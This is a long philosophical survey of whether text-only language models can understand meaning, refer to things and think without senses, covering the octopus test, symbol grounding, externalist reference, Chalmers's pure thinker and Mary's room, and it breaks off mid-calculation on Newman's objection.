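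The octopus gets by at first, because small talk doesn't depend much on the facts. Then A sends instructions for a catapult that throws coconuts and asks how B's turned out. The octopus may have noticed that "coconut" and "mango" turn up in similar messages, but he couldn't pick a coconut out of a pile of objects. He sends something like "great job!", which B often said, and A is satisfied because she assumes B means it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has some sticks and begs for advice on how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail here, since he would have to connect the words to real sticks and a real bear.

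A second example uses Java programs, whose meaning can be defined more exactly than human intentions, as the function from a program's inputs to its outputs. A language model is trained on all the well-formed Java code published on GitHub, without ever seeing what any of the programs produce, and is then asked to run one. Bender and Koller agree that this would be a ridiculous test, and they say that this is their point, because the training data leave out what the model would need. They also accept that real code often includes tests stating what a function should return, but they count a learner that can interpret such tests as partly grounded.

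Their reasoning can be put in four steps:

1. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language.
2. The training data of a text-only model contain only forms.
3. Data that contain only forms don't carry enough information to learn the relation.
4. Therefore a text-only model can't learn meaning.

The first step is a definition, and the second nearly follows from what "text-only" means. The conclusion depends on the third, which the first two do not support. A physicist's data contain instrument readings rather than electrons, but the readings are evidence about electrons because they depend on what electrons do. Similarly, what people write depends partly on what has happened around them. Bender and Koller accept that the octopus learns a reflection of what A and B intend. They still need to show that the octopus could not recover the rest from this reflection, however much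 text it had.

Some evidence comes from studies of how children learn language. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and infants learning English picked up the sounds of Mandarin from a person in the room but not from a recording. Toddlers learn names best when they and an adult are attending to the same object and both know it. Television has pictures as well as words, so the Dutch children had sensory input but no one to talk to. The studies are good evidence about children, but no child has read a library's worth of text before learning to speak, so they don't show what a different kind of learner could get from that much text.

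The third step is most convincing for words like "coconut". The octopus can learn that people crack coconuts and drink from them, but "crack" and "drink" are also just words to him, and in principle some other set of things might be related in the same way. The step is least convincing for words whose meanings are largely their relations to one another, such as number words. A text that uses "three", "five" and "eight" correctly shows most of what there is to know about how they are related.

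### Completely ungrounded, or only shallow?

By 2024, language models could do much more than the octopus. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, a dialogue with GPT-4, admits he was surprised by what they could do but did not change his mind about grounding. He distinguishes direct grounding, through the senses and action, from indirect grounding, through words. Suppose you are on an island where some mushrooms are poisonous. You can find out which ones by trial and error, or someone who knows can tell you which features to look for. Being told helps only if you can already recognise those features.

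Harnad thinks a text-only model can't be grounded even indirectly, because it has no directly grounded words to build on. He says that GPT-4 lacks grounding "completely, not partially". It can still teach someone about a mushroom, as a field guide can, if that person can already recognise gills and spots, because only the learner has to be grounded. He suspects that models perform so well because patterns across an enormous number of people's statements narrow down what a model is likely to say. He also thinks GPT-4 lacks the feeling of understanding a sentence, which he treats as a separate problem.

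*Understanding AI* (2024) distinguishes functional, social and causal grounding, treats each as a matter of degree rather than all-or-nothing, and concludes that language models have an elementary understanding of what they write. Harnad could reply that he means a different relation. That may be so, but then his claim that text-only systems have zero grounding applies only to that relation.

In August 2022, the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, raised a different objection in *AI and the limits of language*. They argued that a system trained on words and sentences alone will never reach a human level of understanding. According to The Decoder's *Why large AI language models don't lead to human-like AI*, their reason was that language contains only a small part of human knowledge, and much of the rest, like the knowledge of animals, isn't in words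 or symbols. They called such systems "doomed" to shallowness, even if training went on until the heat death of the universe. They explicitly claim a permanent limit, but they grant the systems some understanding, which Harnad does not. Their argument is mostly about structural access, such as knowing how objects behave when someone pushes them. In April 2026, LeCun told an audience at Brown University that systems which can manipulate language fool people into thinking they are smart.

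In the 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey, 480 language-processing researchers gave their opinions on whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. They were almost evenly divided, with 51% agreeing and 49% disagreeing. These answers are now mainly of historical interest because the survey took place before the release of ChatGPT, but the disagreement continues. The 2026 textbook by van Duijn and colleagues still covers both the sceptical case and the replies to it.

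### What has happened to the predictions

Bender and Koller tried two of their examples on GPT-2, a text-only model from 2019. Given the bear example, it produced advice to punch the animal with a stick and run to the store. They also prompted it five times with "Three plus five equals", and it never continued with "eight". They wrote that this arithmetic problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond any pure language model.

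That prediction was wrong before they presented the paper in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had described GPT-3, also trained on text. After a few worked examples, GPT-3 correctly answered all the two-digit additions in OpenAI's test and about 80% of the three-digit ones. The bear example now fails too, since text-only models give sensible advice about bears, sticks and catapults. These models were trained on text that included survival manuals, whereas the octopus had heard only two people chatting. But Bender and Koller said that the quantity of text was irrelevant to their argument, and that the octopus could listen for as long as he liked.

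LeCun made a similar mistake. In a January 2022 interview, he said that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it, and that no text would teach a model this because nobody bothers to write it down. Text-only models soon got this right. Browning continues to find failures of everyday physics. Examples on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast included a language model that tried to inflate a couch. Such mistakes show gaps in a particular model's knowledge, but given the earlier examples, they are poor evidence that text could never fill those gaps.

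Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. In an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program and then chose which was human. They chose Llama 3.1, a text-only model from Meta, 56% of the time when it was told to adopt a persona. A five-minute chat is not a very sensitive test, and Harnad wants one that could last a lifetime. The prediction may still be right, but it has less support than it seemed to have in 2020.

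The Java prediction is harder to judge. Models trained on code can often predict what a program will print, but their training data include tests, tutorials and discussions of what programs do. On Bender and Koller's terms, the models' success therefore doesn't refute their argument. But if such data count as more than pure form, the argument applies to few of the text collections that companies train on.

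They had also considered the possibility that a model could learn to translate accurately from separate collections of text in two languages, which would seem to contradict their view. They replied that this might only show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. The same reply can be made to every later success. Someone who always makes it no longer predicts anything about what text-only models can do, so "meaning" must then refer to something other than the knowledge that shows up in performance.

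A text-only system might fail because it lacks experience. In *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, the philosopher Chalmers (2023) distinguishes behaving as if one understands from experiencing understanding, and suggests that current models may do the first without the second. He thinks a system without senses couldn't fully understand redness or how to ride a bicycle, though it might understand them in part. But he denies that thinking and understanding in general require sensory grounding, and notes that text-only models do well on many tasks that aren't about language. A system could therefore know a good deal about red things without fully understanding redness.

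The other possibility is reference, and there Harnad's argument has lost little, because a correct answer about coconuts doesn't show what connects the word to coconuts. A text-only model still can't pick a coconut out of a pile. But many people have never seen a quark or a pangolin and couldn't pick one out either, and most of us think these people can still talk about quarks and pangolins. Harnad would say they can because their other words are grounded. He describes a model's words as parasitic on the grounding of the people who wrote its training text, meaning that the model has no grounding of its own. But that dependence also connects the model to coconuts, since it got its words from people whose words came from dealing with coconuts.

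## Can a text-only system refer to things through the people who wrote the text?

Externalists in the philosophy of language argue that what a word is about depends partly on facts outside the speaker, such as where the word came from. This is how they explain that people can talk about pangolins without having seen one. If they are right, a language model's words may refer to things in the same way.

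### How causes outside the speaker fix reference

In lectures in 1970, Saul Kripke offered a simplified picture of how names work. Parents name a baby, other people pick up the name from them, and it passes from speaker to speaker. Someone who uses the name centuries later refers to that baby because her use is the latest link in this chain. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) illustrate this in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* with a student called Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which credits him with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved this. If Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he tells the friend something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. So his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though the only thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead.

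Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth (1975) extends the point from names to ordinary nouns. Twin Earth is just like our planet, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical composition, which Putnam abbreviates as XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets could have had the same beliefs about "water" and used the word in the same sentences. Yet our word referred to H₂O and theirs to XYZ, because those were the liquids each community had dealt with. Likewise, if two greenhouses had identical logs, an externalist would say that a forecast is about the greenhouse whose thermometers produced the log it was based on.

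Putnam also observed that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If such a person points at an elm and calls it a beech, they have made a mistake, so their word "beech" must already refer to beeches. Putnam thought it does because they defer to people who know about trees.

Putnam thought that even a perfect likeness refers to nothing without such a connection. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he imagined an ant whose track in the sand looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and has no connection with him, so Putnam denied that the line depicts him. Tracing the letters of Churchill's name would make no difference. The question is whether language models are more like Luke or the ant.

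### Inheriting a word's history

Mandelkern and Linzen think that models look much closer to Luke. They agree with the sceptic that forms alone don't determine what anything refers to, but they deny that a model receives only forms. The training text comes from people whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano, and the strings have that history whether or not the model can detect it. Luke can't detect it either. He has also never met Peano and could not tell him from Gödel, so lacking such experiences and abilities doesn't disqualify a model.

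The question is then whether a model belongs to a community whose use of the word leads back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen count chatbots' fairly normal conversation as some evidence that models do, but they don't claim to have settled it. Their thesis concerns only whether the words a model produces refer, and leaves aside whether the model itself refers to things as a speaker does.

### Must a model intend to defer?

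In Kripke's picture, people who receive a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people they got it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to your pet aardvark, you are no longer talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention can't be very demanding, since young children use names successfully without thinking about reference or communities. They leave open whether a model could have even this minimal intention, because intending might require consciousness or goals of one's own.

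Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models can't refer to things through the people who wrote the text. In one example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Most people would still judge that Sita has said something false, so what she meant by "bat" depended on her own intention. They argue that this holds generally, because any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and only speakers' intentions and beliefs determine which one it belongs to. On their view, a model's output has no literal meaning, although readers can learn from it by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it.

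They don't require Sita to think consciously about meaning. An implicit intention is enough, and she has one if the right concept explains why she chose the word. They argue that models lack even this because tokenizers split words without regard to meaning, training rewards only the prediction of tokens, and "bat" gets the same vector whichever sort of bat is meant. But the vector is the same only until attention adds the context. After that, the vector for "bat" in a passage about caves differs from the one in a passage about cricket. It's hard to say whether such a difference amounts to an implicit intention, but if an intention consists in what an inner state does, one has to look at what the trained network's states do. A description of the training procedure can't answer the question, for the reason Millière and Buckner gave in describing the Redescription Fallacy.

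In another, more interesting argument, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose texts match ours letter for letter but whose words mean something wildly different. A model trained on that community's texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on ours, and would give the same answers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model's outputs are sensitive only to statistical stand-ins for being understandable, not to whether anyone can in fact understand them. But an externalist can accept all of this, since it is Twin Earth with networks in place of people. The inhabitants of Earth and Twin Earth are also alike on the inside, and nobody concludes from this that their words refer to nothing.

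According to Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), the philosopher Koch has argued that models can inherit the reference of names through the chains of communication Kripke described. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* replies that Koch misunderstands how models use internet posts as data, and that no intention to refer, however indirect, lies behind ChatGPT's use of a name.

Another approach doesn't require the model to have intentions. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the original means, although the copier intends nothing. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald think that a model's outputs derive their meaning in a comparable way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copy has meaning only because the copier preserves the meaning of the original. They use their example of the matching texts to argue that models aren't sensitive to meaning in the way this would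 require. *The Vector Grounding Problem* notes that a model, unlike a copier, mostly writes new sentences. This difference is serious for whole sentences but matters less for names, because a new sentence can contain a name that people have used for a century.

This objection has little to do with text as an input channel. If models lack the necessary intentions, adding a camera won't give them those intentions, and the objection wouldn't apply to a text-only system that had them.

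### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière begin from a model's internal states instead of its words. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they ask how vectors that a network manipulates purely as numbers could be about anything in the world, without people interpreting them. It is Harnad's question over again for neural networks. They think the word "grounding" has caused confusion, and they separate five things that people use it for:

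| Kind of grounding | What it connects |
|---|---|
| Referential | a representation of dogs with actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | a representation of dogs with stored sights, sounds and movements |
| Relational | the word "dog" with other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | one speaker's understanding of "dog" with another's |
| Epistemic | the word "dog" with a store of facts about dogs |

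They argue that only referential grounding would solve the problem. Harnad's own solution was sensorimotor, but a stored image of a horse is another internal state, and we still need to explain what makes it an image of a horse. To illustrate this, an earlier version of their paper imagines a device that records everything a person senses and does over a lifetime. A network trained to predict the next moment of such recordings would link "football" to the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick, but like a language model, it would still be working from data that other people had gathered. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

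Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions for referential grounding from theories of representation that philosophers developed for animals. A state must carry information about the thing it represents, possibly through a long chain of causes. It must also have a history of selection, meaning that evolution, learning or training kept the state because it carried that information. The second condition makes error possible. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't misrepresent fire because it has no function. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by doing so, and a heart that doesn't pump is defective. Similarly, some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, and they misrepresent the scene when they fire with no edge there.

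Text-only models meet the condition about information fairly easily. People write about uranium because of what uranium does, so the text carries information about uranium. The condition about selection is harder to meet, since the initial training rewards a model only for predicting tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, in which developers reward factually accurate answers. An internal state that helps a model give true answers about uranium then survives partly because it carries information about uranium.

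Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that prediction alone can be enough in narrow domains. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello, and found that it encoded the position on the board. When they altered its internal state so that one of the opponent's pieces counted as its own, its predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Training had apparently favoured states that track the board because they helped the network predict the next move. But games have fixed rules and a small set of pieces, and Coelho Mollo and Millière don't expect the same to hold for everything people write about.

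*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, disputes their account of what training selects. It argues that initial training makes a model's states represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts them toward representing human beliefs. Suppose the people who rate a model's answers all wrongly believe that sugar makes children hyperactive. A state that tracks the raters' opinion will get more reward than one that tracks the effects of sugar. When the raters are right, both states get the same reward, so we can't tell from most of the model's training history which one was selected.

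This is a good objection to the argument from fine-tuning, but it doesn't apply only to machines. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a frog's visual system represents flies or just small dark moving things, since detecting either would get the frog fed in its normal surroundings. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such worries about exactly what a state represents are misguided. The objection is also weaker when the reward doesn't depend on opinion. If developers run a model's code and reward the model only when the program works, a broken program earns no reward, whatever beliefs the raters share.

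### Meaning as a role among other concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill instead appeal to conceptual role semantics, the view that a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts. Reference can't be all there is to meaning. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people had to discover that, and "unicorn" means something although there are no unicorns. If meaning depends on relations between internal states, a model trained on text might have acquired a good deal of it.

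The theory works best for words like "and". From "it is raining" and "it is cold" one may infer "it is raining and it is cold", and from the longer sentence either part. On this view, someone who reliably follows these rules means by "and" what everyone else means by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit can have the same pattern, with an output that is on only when both inputs are on, and nobody thinks the circuit means "and". They say a system expresses "and" only if the things it joins are already claims that could be true or false. This condition is reasonable, but it makes the objection depend on their earlier argument that a model's outputs never express such claims.

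Twin Earth is a bigger problem, because "water" has the same role in people's thoughts on both planets but refers to different liquids. Role therefore can't determine reference. One could accept both theories by saying that a model's words get their roles from patterns in text and their reference from the text's history. Conceptual role would then explain how the model reasons about water, and the text's history would explain why it reasons about our liquid and not theirs.

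### Is borrowed grounding enough?

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, accept that models exploit the connections that human authors have made, but they regard this as a way round the grounding problem and not a solution to it. They compare two routes from a question to claims about the world. A person consults texts and interprets them, and also has a direct link to the world through experience. A model turns a prompt into an output, which the user then interprets. For a person in situation h, the model's answer is sound if

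P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Here P_AI(h) is the set of claims that users draw from the output, and P_human(h) is the set that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable texts. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Air Canada's chatbot failed this test when it described a refund policy that the airline did not have. A shopping company's chatbot also failed when it gave correct advice about the programming language Python, because nothing in the company's own material supported that advice.

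The Python case shows that the formula measures how faithful a model is to its sources, not whether the model's words refer. The diagram of the two routes doesn't settle that question either, because it assigns all interpretation to the user from the start, so the answer has to come from the philosophical argument. Floridi and colleagues say that a model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France", and not that Paris is the capital of France. They say the model has inherited the structure that human experience gave to the text, but that "inheritance is not possession", which is an odd way to put it because people usually do own what they inherit.

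Floridi and colleagues are right that a text-only model has no experience of the world that doesn't pass through human writing. This limit is permanent because it follows from what "text-only" means. But Luke has no experience of Peano either. They could answer that Luke has experience of many other things, and that he belongs to a community where others can ask him to justify what he says. I think this answer points to a real gap in the externalist case, or at least in its examples. Kripke's and Putnam's speakers are all people with bodies and ordinary lives. The examples show that a speaker can refer to a thing without any experience of it, but they leave open whether a speaker with no experience at all could refer to anything.

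Rhee accepts the externalist account but considers it incomplete. A chain of use may explain why the words "Golden Gate Bridge" are connected to a particular bridge, but not how a network uses that connection. To explain this, Rhee adds the "referential profile", the pattern of descriptions, inferences, distinctions and corrections by which people keep track of what they are talking about. We can't look into other people's minds, so we judge whether they are referring to Paris by how they use the word. Training turns traces of these patterns into numerical relations spread across a network, which lets a model treat Paris in France differently from Paris in Texas. Rhee calls the result derivative reference and denies that models refer as humans do.

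Profiles help with a problem Hattiangadi and Schoubye raised about names. Millions of people are called Muhammad, and if the model's word referred to whoever appears most often in its training text, a message about a customer's credit score might be about a famous boxer. A network that uses the context to activate the right profile can avoid this mistake. But profiles can't replace the chain of use, because a profile can fit something the word doesn't refer to. Luke's meagre profile of Peano fits Gödel, and the Twin Earth profile of water fits our water.

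### The brain in a vat

Putnam told the story of the ant to prepare for a more famous one, in which all thinking creatures are, and always have been, brains in a vat of nutrients. A computer feeds them experiences of an ordinary world. This arrangement came about by chance, so nobody outside designed it. One brain thinks "There is a tree in front of me." Putnam argues that its word "tree" doesn't refer to trees, because no tree has ever affected how the brain uses the word. The word refers to whatever regularly causes the brain's experiences of trees, perhaps some feature of the computer program.

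The same goes for "vat". When the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it isn't thinking about the real vat that contains it, and its thought is false. Putnam concluded from this that we can't be such brains. Many philosophers doubt that this follows. The argument also doesn't cover a brain removed from its body last night, since its words would still refer to what they did before.

David Chalmers drew a different lesson in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003). He doesn't think we can rule out that we have always lived in a computer simulation, but he denies that most of our beliefs would then be false. Tables would still exist, and if we discovered the simulation, we would learn that they are ultimately made of computation, much as we have already learned that they are mostly empty space. On this view, a brain that has always been in a vat is largely right about the world it lives in.

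If words refer to what causes a system's inputs, a text-only model has some claim to refer to trees, because people saw trees and wrote about them in the text it receives. By the same principle, Putnam's brain in a vat cannot refer to our trees. It resembles the model in receiving everything through a single artificial channel, but no tree is among the causes of its inputs.

Mandelkern and Linzen describe a closer case. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, where his only contact with anyone is through a screen that shows text and lets him reply by brainwaves. Somehow he learns to use it, and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" and the old falsehood about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to agree that Izzy has joined our community and that his "Peano" refers to Peano. If so, reference requires very little experience, and none of it has to be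 of the things that most words are about. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, so someone who doubts that machines intend anything can accept that Izzy refers and deny that a model does.

Another question is which cause of a model's input determines what its words refer to. A coconut, someone's belief about it, the sentence they wrote and the file that stored it all helped to produce that input. By analogy with Chalmers's reading, one might say that the model's world consists of text and its word "coconut" refers to a pattern in that text. If a model repeats the popular myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, this textual reading implies that it has correctly described what many people write, while the inherited reading implies that it has made a false claim about brains. The people who wrote the text and those who read the answer use "brain" to refer to brains, and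 they would check the claim by examining some, whereas Putnam's brain in a vat has no such people around it. Their use of the word favours the inherited reading for the words a model produces, although its internal states might still track what people write.

The analogy with Chalmers also fails because the simulation responds to the brain's actions, changing the view when the brain tries to turn its head, and is detailed and consistent enough to serve as a physical world. Training text doesn't respond to the model's actions, and it is full of gaps and contradictions. It is much easier to believe that a simulated table is a table than that a written description of one is. So if a model's words refer to tables, they refer to the ones people sit at, and the model may know no more about them than Luke knows about Peano.

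## What could a mind without senses think and know?

Kripke's and Putnam's speakers had all perceived something, and even Izzy in his sensory deprivation chamber had a screen. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a mind that had never sensed anything could think. Aristotle wrote that the soul never thinks without an image, and David Hume traced all our simple ideas back to sense impressions, whereas Descartes held that the pure intellect works independently of the senses. Chalmers returns to this dispute in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) because many critics of language models take the empiricists' side. They argue that language models don't think, because genuine thought requires senses and language models have none.

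### The sense-thought thesis and the floating man

Chalmers calls the critics' main premise the sense-thought thesis. It is the claim that, necessarily, if a being thinks at some time, it was able to sense at that time or earlier. "Or earlier" allows for someone who loses every sense and goes on thinking, and "necessarily" extends the claim to every possible thinker. The thesis is more plausible if restricted to humans, since a baby with no working senses, not even of its own body, would probably never learn to think. But that version has no bearing on machines. Aristotle and Aquinas accepted only the restricted version, because they held that angels can think without senses.

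Seeing a tomato involves an input from outside, a felt experience and a picture-like representation. Chalmers counts anything with even one of these features as sensing, but he excludes introspection, the awareness of one's own thoughts. This broad definition makes the thesis less demanding and so harder to refute, which is fair to his opponents.

The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna gave the classic example of thought without sensation. He imagined a man who comes into existence fully grown, floating in still air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they don't touch. Avicenna had no doubt that this man would affirm his own existence, though he would affirm nothing about his limbs or anything outside him. On a common reading, Avicenna wanted to show that the self is distinct from the body. A later philosopher, Matthew of Aquasparta, used the same thought experiment to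 argue that self-consciousness doesn't require sensory knowledge.

The floating man still has senses. He would see if someone uncovered his eyes, and he may be able to picture things or feel hungry. Chalmers therefore defines a pure thinker as a being that can think but has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery. He knows of no human example. Helen Keller is sometimes mentioned, but she had touch, taste and smell, and wasn't born deaf or blind.

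### Is a pure thinker possible?

We can imagine an AI system with no inputs that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. This description contains no obvious contradiction. Chalmers relies on the principle that what we can conceive in this way is possible unless something defeats the inference.

Thinking might require senses even if we can conceive of it without them. People could once conceive of water without hydrogen, but chemists discovered that water is H₂O, so a liquid without hydrogen could only be a lookalike. Psychologists might similarly discover that thinking consists of some underlying process that requires senses. A machine that did arithmetic without senses would then be doing something else, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He doubts that the concept of thinking is tied so closely to how humans do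 it, and adds that a machine that schminked would be on a par with one that thought.

He then considers five theories that might reveal such a hidden connection. Each has a weak form that applies to some thoughts and a strong form that applies to all of them. He accepts or at least tolerates the weak forms, but only a strong form would rule out pure thinkers.

Strong concept empiricism is the view that every concept consists partly of sensory experience or sensory representation. The view is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz have argued that even people's mathematical concepts have a sensory basis, but Chalmers thinks the evidence on abstract concepts goes against their position. Barsalou allows that an AI system might have concepts of a different kind.

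Strong externalism is the view that every thought depends on the thinker's surroundings. Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment supports this view for "water", and Tyler Burge showed that someone can have almost any concept, even "two", by deferring to other people who use the word. Chalmers replies that a thinker who defers to nobody might still think that two plus two is four.

Chalmers himself and the philosopher Andy Clark proposed the extended mind thesis, arguing that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if it does the job that memory does in someone else's head. That comparison presupposes ordinary cases of thinking without tools, so it can't show that all thinking needs them. Strong embodied and enactive theories hold that all thinking consists partly of bodily processes or movement. Proving a theorem about primes may require mental action, such as deciding which step to try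 next, but it is hard to see why it would require being able to move an arm.

These replies are brief, as Chalmers admits, and thought may have a hidden essence that he hasn't considered. Still, critics now have to explain why arithmetic in particular should depend on senses. Another difficulty is that a pure thinker has no inputs from which to learn concepts, so a designer with senses would have to build them in, or they would have to arise by luck. This doesn't rule out a pure thinker, but it would be quite unlike a model that learned from trillions of words.

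### What it could think about, and what language adds

Chalmers also considers a "pure thinker/talker", which understands and produces language but has no other senses. The table sets out his view of both beings.

| Concepts | Pure thinker | With language as well |
|---|---|---|
| "two", "plus", "and", "exists" | yes | yes |
| "I", "think", "cause", "law", "truth" | yes | yes |
| "Obama", "water" | only through a description | yes, through other people's words |
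| "that person" | no | yes, if another speaker has already picked the person out |
| space | as mathematical structure | as mathematical structure, arguably no more |
| "red", "painful", "loud" | in part at best | in part |
| walking, riding a bicycle | some theory, no know-how | more theory, no know-how |

A mind without senses could think "I think, therefore I am". It could also form hypotheses about things outside itself, such as that another thinker exists, or that there are three quantities related by a certain law. If it can introspect, it might support some of these hypotheses by asking what best explains the order of its thoughts. It might also get a concept of time from the way one thought follows another. Without introspection, it could only speculate about things outside itself.

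The philosopher Catherine Wilson has described the similar condition of Descartes's immortal souls after bodily death as "almost nothing". Chalmers agrees that it wouldn't be much fun, but such a being could still think about mathematics, logic and much of philosophy. He describes its view of the world beyond minds as largely structural, meaning that it could know or guess how things are related, but not what they are like to perceive.

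Language also lets a mind without senses think about particular people and substances. If the thinker/talker receives the sentences "Obama was US president from January 2009 through 2017" and "Obama is from Hawaii", it can begin to think about Obama himself, much as Luke could text his friend about Peano. It can begin to think about water in the same way.

Language also gives a mind without senses evidence. In *Can Large Language Models Think?*, Chalmers (2023) gives the example of a huge collection of questions and answers about the New York subway. One answer is that City Hall is three stops downtown from 8th Street on the N, R or W line. A system that looked for the best explanation of many such answers could work out how the stations are connected, and what words such as "downtown" mean in terms of those connections.

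None of this shows that any existing language model thinks. Chalmers leaves that open, since there may be objections unrelated to the senses. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) suggests that if language models think at all, they probably do so only by association, without the rational connections between thoughts that people can make. Language models also aren't strictly pure thinkers, because Chalmers defines senses broadly enough to include text input. But this doesn't help the critics, because if text counts as a sense, language models have one, and if it doesn't, the possibility of a pure thinker/talker shows that understanding doesn't require one.

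Mathematics is the most promising subject for a mind without senses to master, although Chalmers hesitates over geometry, where people may depend on spatial thinking. Programs called proof checkers test every logical step of a proof using only symbols, so whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on what anything looks like. AI systems now write proofs that pass these checks, but this is weak evidence that a mind without senses could find such proofs. Most leading models also take in images, and even a text-only model would have learned from mathematicians who could see their own diagrams.

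### What Mary doesn't know

The concept "red" is in the last part of the table because of a thought experiment in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, by the philosopher Frank Jackson (1982). A brilliant scientist called Mary has to study the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white television. She learns everything that physics, chemistry and biology could tell her about colour vision, including which wavelengths from the sky reach the eye and how they lead someone to say "The sky is blue." Then she leaves the room and sees colours for the first time. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something. Since she already had all the physical information, he concluded that some information isn't physical, and that physicalism, the view that all information is physical, must be false.

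Martine Nida-Rümelin's variation on the Mary case, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, helps to separate two things Mary might lack, an experience and a fact. Marianna also grows up without colour, but she then moves to a room with abstract paintings and arbitrarily coloured furniture, where she learns what it is like to see red and blue. She still hasn't seen the sky, and when someone shows her four coloured slides, she can't tell which one matches it and may even guess the red one. So Marianna has experienced blue without knowing that this is how the sky looks to people, whereas Mary in her room can say correctly that the sky looks blue but has never had the experience.

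Philosophers disagree about what Mary lacked besides the experience of seeing red, and each reading gives a different account of what a text-only system would be missing.

Jackson originally argued that Mary lacked a fact. If he was right, a text-only system that knew all of science would still not know some truths about human experience.

Most physicalists instead say that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares her to John, who is in Amsterdam but believes he is in Venice. He knows that John is in Amsterdam, but he has forgotten that he is John. When he finds out where he is, he gains knowledge, but arguably he learns no new fact about anyone's location. Similarly, Mary may already know every fact about seeing red under a scientific description, and then gain a concept that people normally get by having the experience. But according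 to *Notes to Qualia* (Nida-Rümelin and O Conaill, 2019), the philosopher Ball argues that Mary could have such concepts before leaving the room, even without a linguistic community.

On a third reading, the ability hypothesis, Mary becomes able to imagine, remember and recognise red but learns no fact, old or new. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* objects that she can't acquire these abilities without knowing what red is like, so this knowledge can't simply consist of them. Others say that she becomes acquainted with an experience, as one gets to know a city by going there, and that this isn't knowledge of a fact either.

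Finally, some deny that a Mary who really knew everything physical would learn anything. Jackson himself eventually gave up his conclusion. He argues in *Postscript on Qualia* that the redness of red things can in principle be deduced from enough information about the physical nature of our world, even though it seems otherwise. If so, the information Mary had in the room was complete.

The old-fact reading has an advantage over Jackson's original one because it explains why seeing red feels like a discovery without assuming that the world contains anything extra. But we can't use the thought experiment to tell which reading is right, since Mary would be equally surprised either way. Chalmers points out that if she were an ideal reasoner, it isn't clear that her release would let her answer any new questions. A test on colour might therefore fail to reveal that a system had never seen any.

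Mary is also much better off than a text-only model. She has seen black, white and every shade of grey, so she knows what it is to see, and she can feel pain. A model given a camera might still not catch up with her. Mary's new experience of colour depends on eyes and a brain that were already equipped for it, and Chalmers finds it puzzling that images and text should differ so much for a model that processes both in much the same way.

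### Is structure enough?

If a pure thinker knows only how things outside it are related, it may know very little. Bertrand Russell proposed in 1927 that all of us are in this position, because we know the qualities of our own perceptions but can infer only the structure of whatever causes them. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), which begins with what it means for two systems to share a structure. If we draw a dot for each person in a group and join two dots whenever those two people know each other, the people and the dots have the same structure. The dots match the people one to one and the lines match the acquaintances, although a dot is nothing like a person.

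Now suppose a pure thinker believes that there are four things outside it, and that some relation links them in a ring. Newman's example of a ring is four people, A, B, C and D, where A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, D knows A, and the other two pairs have never met. Four things make six pairs. In logic, any selection of pairs counts as a relation, even if it is only a list, so the number of two-way relations among four things is

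2⁶ = 64

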